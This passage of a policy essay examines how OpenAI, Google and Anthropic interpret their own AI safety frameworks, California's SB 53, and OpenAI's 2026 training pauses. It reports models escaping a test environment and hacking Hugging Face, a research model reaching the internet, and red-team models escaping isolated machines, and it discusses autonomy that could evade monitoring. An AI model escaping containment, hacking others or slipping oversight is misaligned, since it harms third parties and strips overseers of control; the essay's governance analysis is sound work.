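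The text mostly supports the critics. In a table's entry for models with High cybersecurity capability, the risk column mentions long-range autonomy, because a model that had it might get around OpenAI's monitoring. The next column, which lists the safeguards, requires protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" and does not mention autonomy. OpenAI can argue that the safeguard makes sense only where the risk exists. Another table gives that reading a little support by listing a misalignment report as a "potential response" to long-range autonomy.

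Even on OpenAI's reading, someone had to decide what to do about a capability that nobody could measure. OpenAI treated the lack of a good test as a reason not to require the safeguards, much as Debian had given firmware the benefit of the doubt in 2008. Six months after releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI took the opposite approach with another model and tightened its security because it could not rule out a dangerous capability. Both sides would have had less to argue about if OpenAI's framework had said how to handle such doubts.

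Google had a similar dispute that February. It had promised to carry out evaluations whenever an update brought "a material increase in performance". On 12 February it released a new version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini models, which scored 84.6 per cent on a difficult reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 per cent. Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations applied, and later added that it had carried out other evaluations. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the Midas Project suspected that Deep Think had been running on the newer model all along.

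Both companies interpreted their own rules in a way that suited them, and no independent body could decide whether they were right before customers had the product. OpenAI's case is the clearer example of reinterpretation because anyone can compare the rule with the company's explanation, while Google's depends on a fact that only Google knew.

### What California's SB 53 adds

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers of the most powerful AI models to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Unlike Musk, who had to establish his right to sue OpenAI, the attorney general only has to show that the company did not follow its framework.

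But the company still decides what its framework says, and it can weaken a promise without anyone's permission. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In the simple model, SB 53 discourages companies from breaking their rules but does little to discourage them from changing them, so a company that finds a rule inconvenient should rewrite it before breaking it. The penalty for a breach is also small relative to the value of a large developer. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and Gallagher gives OpenAI's value as $730 billion.

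Companies can also choose which of their documents the law applies to. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the RSP, with levels of risk but no binding safeguards for them. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for AI. OpenAI said it would keep using the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

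A company can have an innocent reason for keeping two documents. Legislatures define terms such as "catastrophic risk" differently, and the company may not want to revise its internal safety policy whenever one of them changes a definition. But in February 2026, this separation also let Anthropic drop its promise to pause, apparently without changing the document that SB 53 requires it to follow.

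The voluntary documents may still have some legal significance, because SB 53 also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. A company that promoted its voluntary policy while ignoring it could violate this rule, unless its statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, thinks the law's flexibility is a strength, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to write good technical standards. Gallagher partly agrees, but she points out that someone other than the companies could write them. In the United States, for example, an independent board of experts, overseen by a federal regulator, writes the accounting rules that public companies follow.

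### Did any commitment require OpenAI's pauses?

OpenAI's conduct in August and September 2026 is the best evidence that a framework can restrain a developer. In July, some of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, an unreleased model. The next day, it announced that it was introducing stricter security controls and pausing any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them (OpenAI, 2026, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*).

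On 18 August OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. This form of training rewards a model for good results. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold, and new monitoring was adding roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it covered.

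OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra was its first Critical model, and released it two days later with stronger protections. It paused training of its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. During that pause it delayed the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI was worried about unauthorised behaviour.

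The table compares these decisions with the 2025 framework.

| What OpenAI did | Nearest rule in the framework | Did the rule require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Paused Astra work that lacked stricter security | Halt development of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Yes, if Astra was Critical, and perhaps a wider halt |
| Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks | Keep appropriate security controls during development of High models | It required the controls, but not explicitly a pause |
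| Paused training again in September | Review safeguards that do not work as expected, and protect Critical models during development | Not explicitly, though continuing could have broken it |
| Delayed GPT-6.1 Astra | Have adequate safeguards before releasing a High or Critical model | Yes, if the problem created a risk of severe harm |

OpenAI said that it was following its preparedness framework. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), its head of global affairs wrote that the company would slow or stop work it could not make safe "as we have done before and as required per our preparedness framework".

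A strict reader might say that OpenAI did too little. Its rule is to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, but some training and testing of Astra continued in August under the new controls. OpenAI could answer that it did not yet know Astra was Critical, and that it had specified stricter safeguards as soon as it suspected this.

OpenAI did not update its Preparedness Framework before releasing Astra, although in April 2025 it had written that it expected to do so before any of its models became Critical. On 18 August 2026 it said that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework" and would revise the document. But OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, more than three weeks after Astra's release, reports that the company was still working on a framework for its new practices.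 This was not a breach, because OpenAI had said that it expected to make the update but had not quite promised to. Still, the update would have been the natural place to specify what a Critical model needs, and outsiders could then have compared Astra's safeguards with a standard that OpenAI had set beforehand.

It is harder to know whether OpenAI would have paused without any framework. Its models had just hacked another company, so it had plenty of other reasons to stop, including lawsuits, regulators and fear of what the models would do next. SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training* quotes Altman's explanation of the August pause, which was that OpenAI had always said it would act "if we felt that model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety". That describes a judgement by OpenAI's leaders more than a rule they had to follow.

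The framework probably mattered most in the decision about Astra on 7 August. Astra had not been involved in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI interrupted work on a valuable product within a day of concluding that test results might put the model over a threshold it had published 16 months earlier. This is close to keeping a promise against its commercial interest, although the sacrifice was modest. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after the announcement and called it the most capable model it had broadly deployed. A developer can evidently pause alone for a few weeks and remain competitive, which weakens Anthropic's argument as applied to short pauses, but not to a pause that lasts a year.

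OpenAI has since adopted more specific rules. In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes training its most advanced models without live internet access and requiring a review before staff can use a research model and another before release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that a central system can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI had also used its strongest models to attack the new barriers, and its *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the models found ways to escape from isolated machines and reach the internet. The company wrote these rules after its safeguards had failed, so it knew much more about what it was promising than it did in 2018 or even 2025.

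Only someone with access to OpenAI's systems could check whether it follows the rules, by timing the 35 seconds or seeing whether a review had delayed a release. Outsiders can't always establish even simpler facts, such as whether a team still exists. In its first framework, OpenAI gave the technical work to a Preparedness team. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported in August 2026 that the company had disbanded this team the month before, but OpenAI denied it. Lehane accepted in September that AI laboratories "largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks", and asked Congress for mandatory standards with independent verification.
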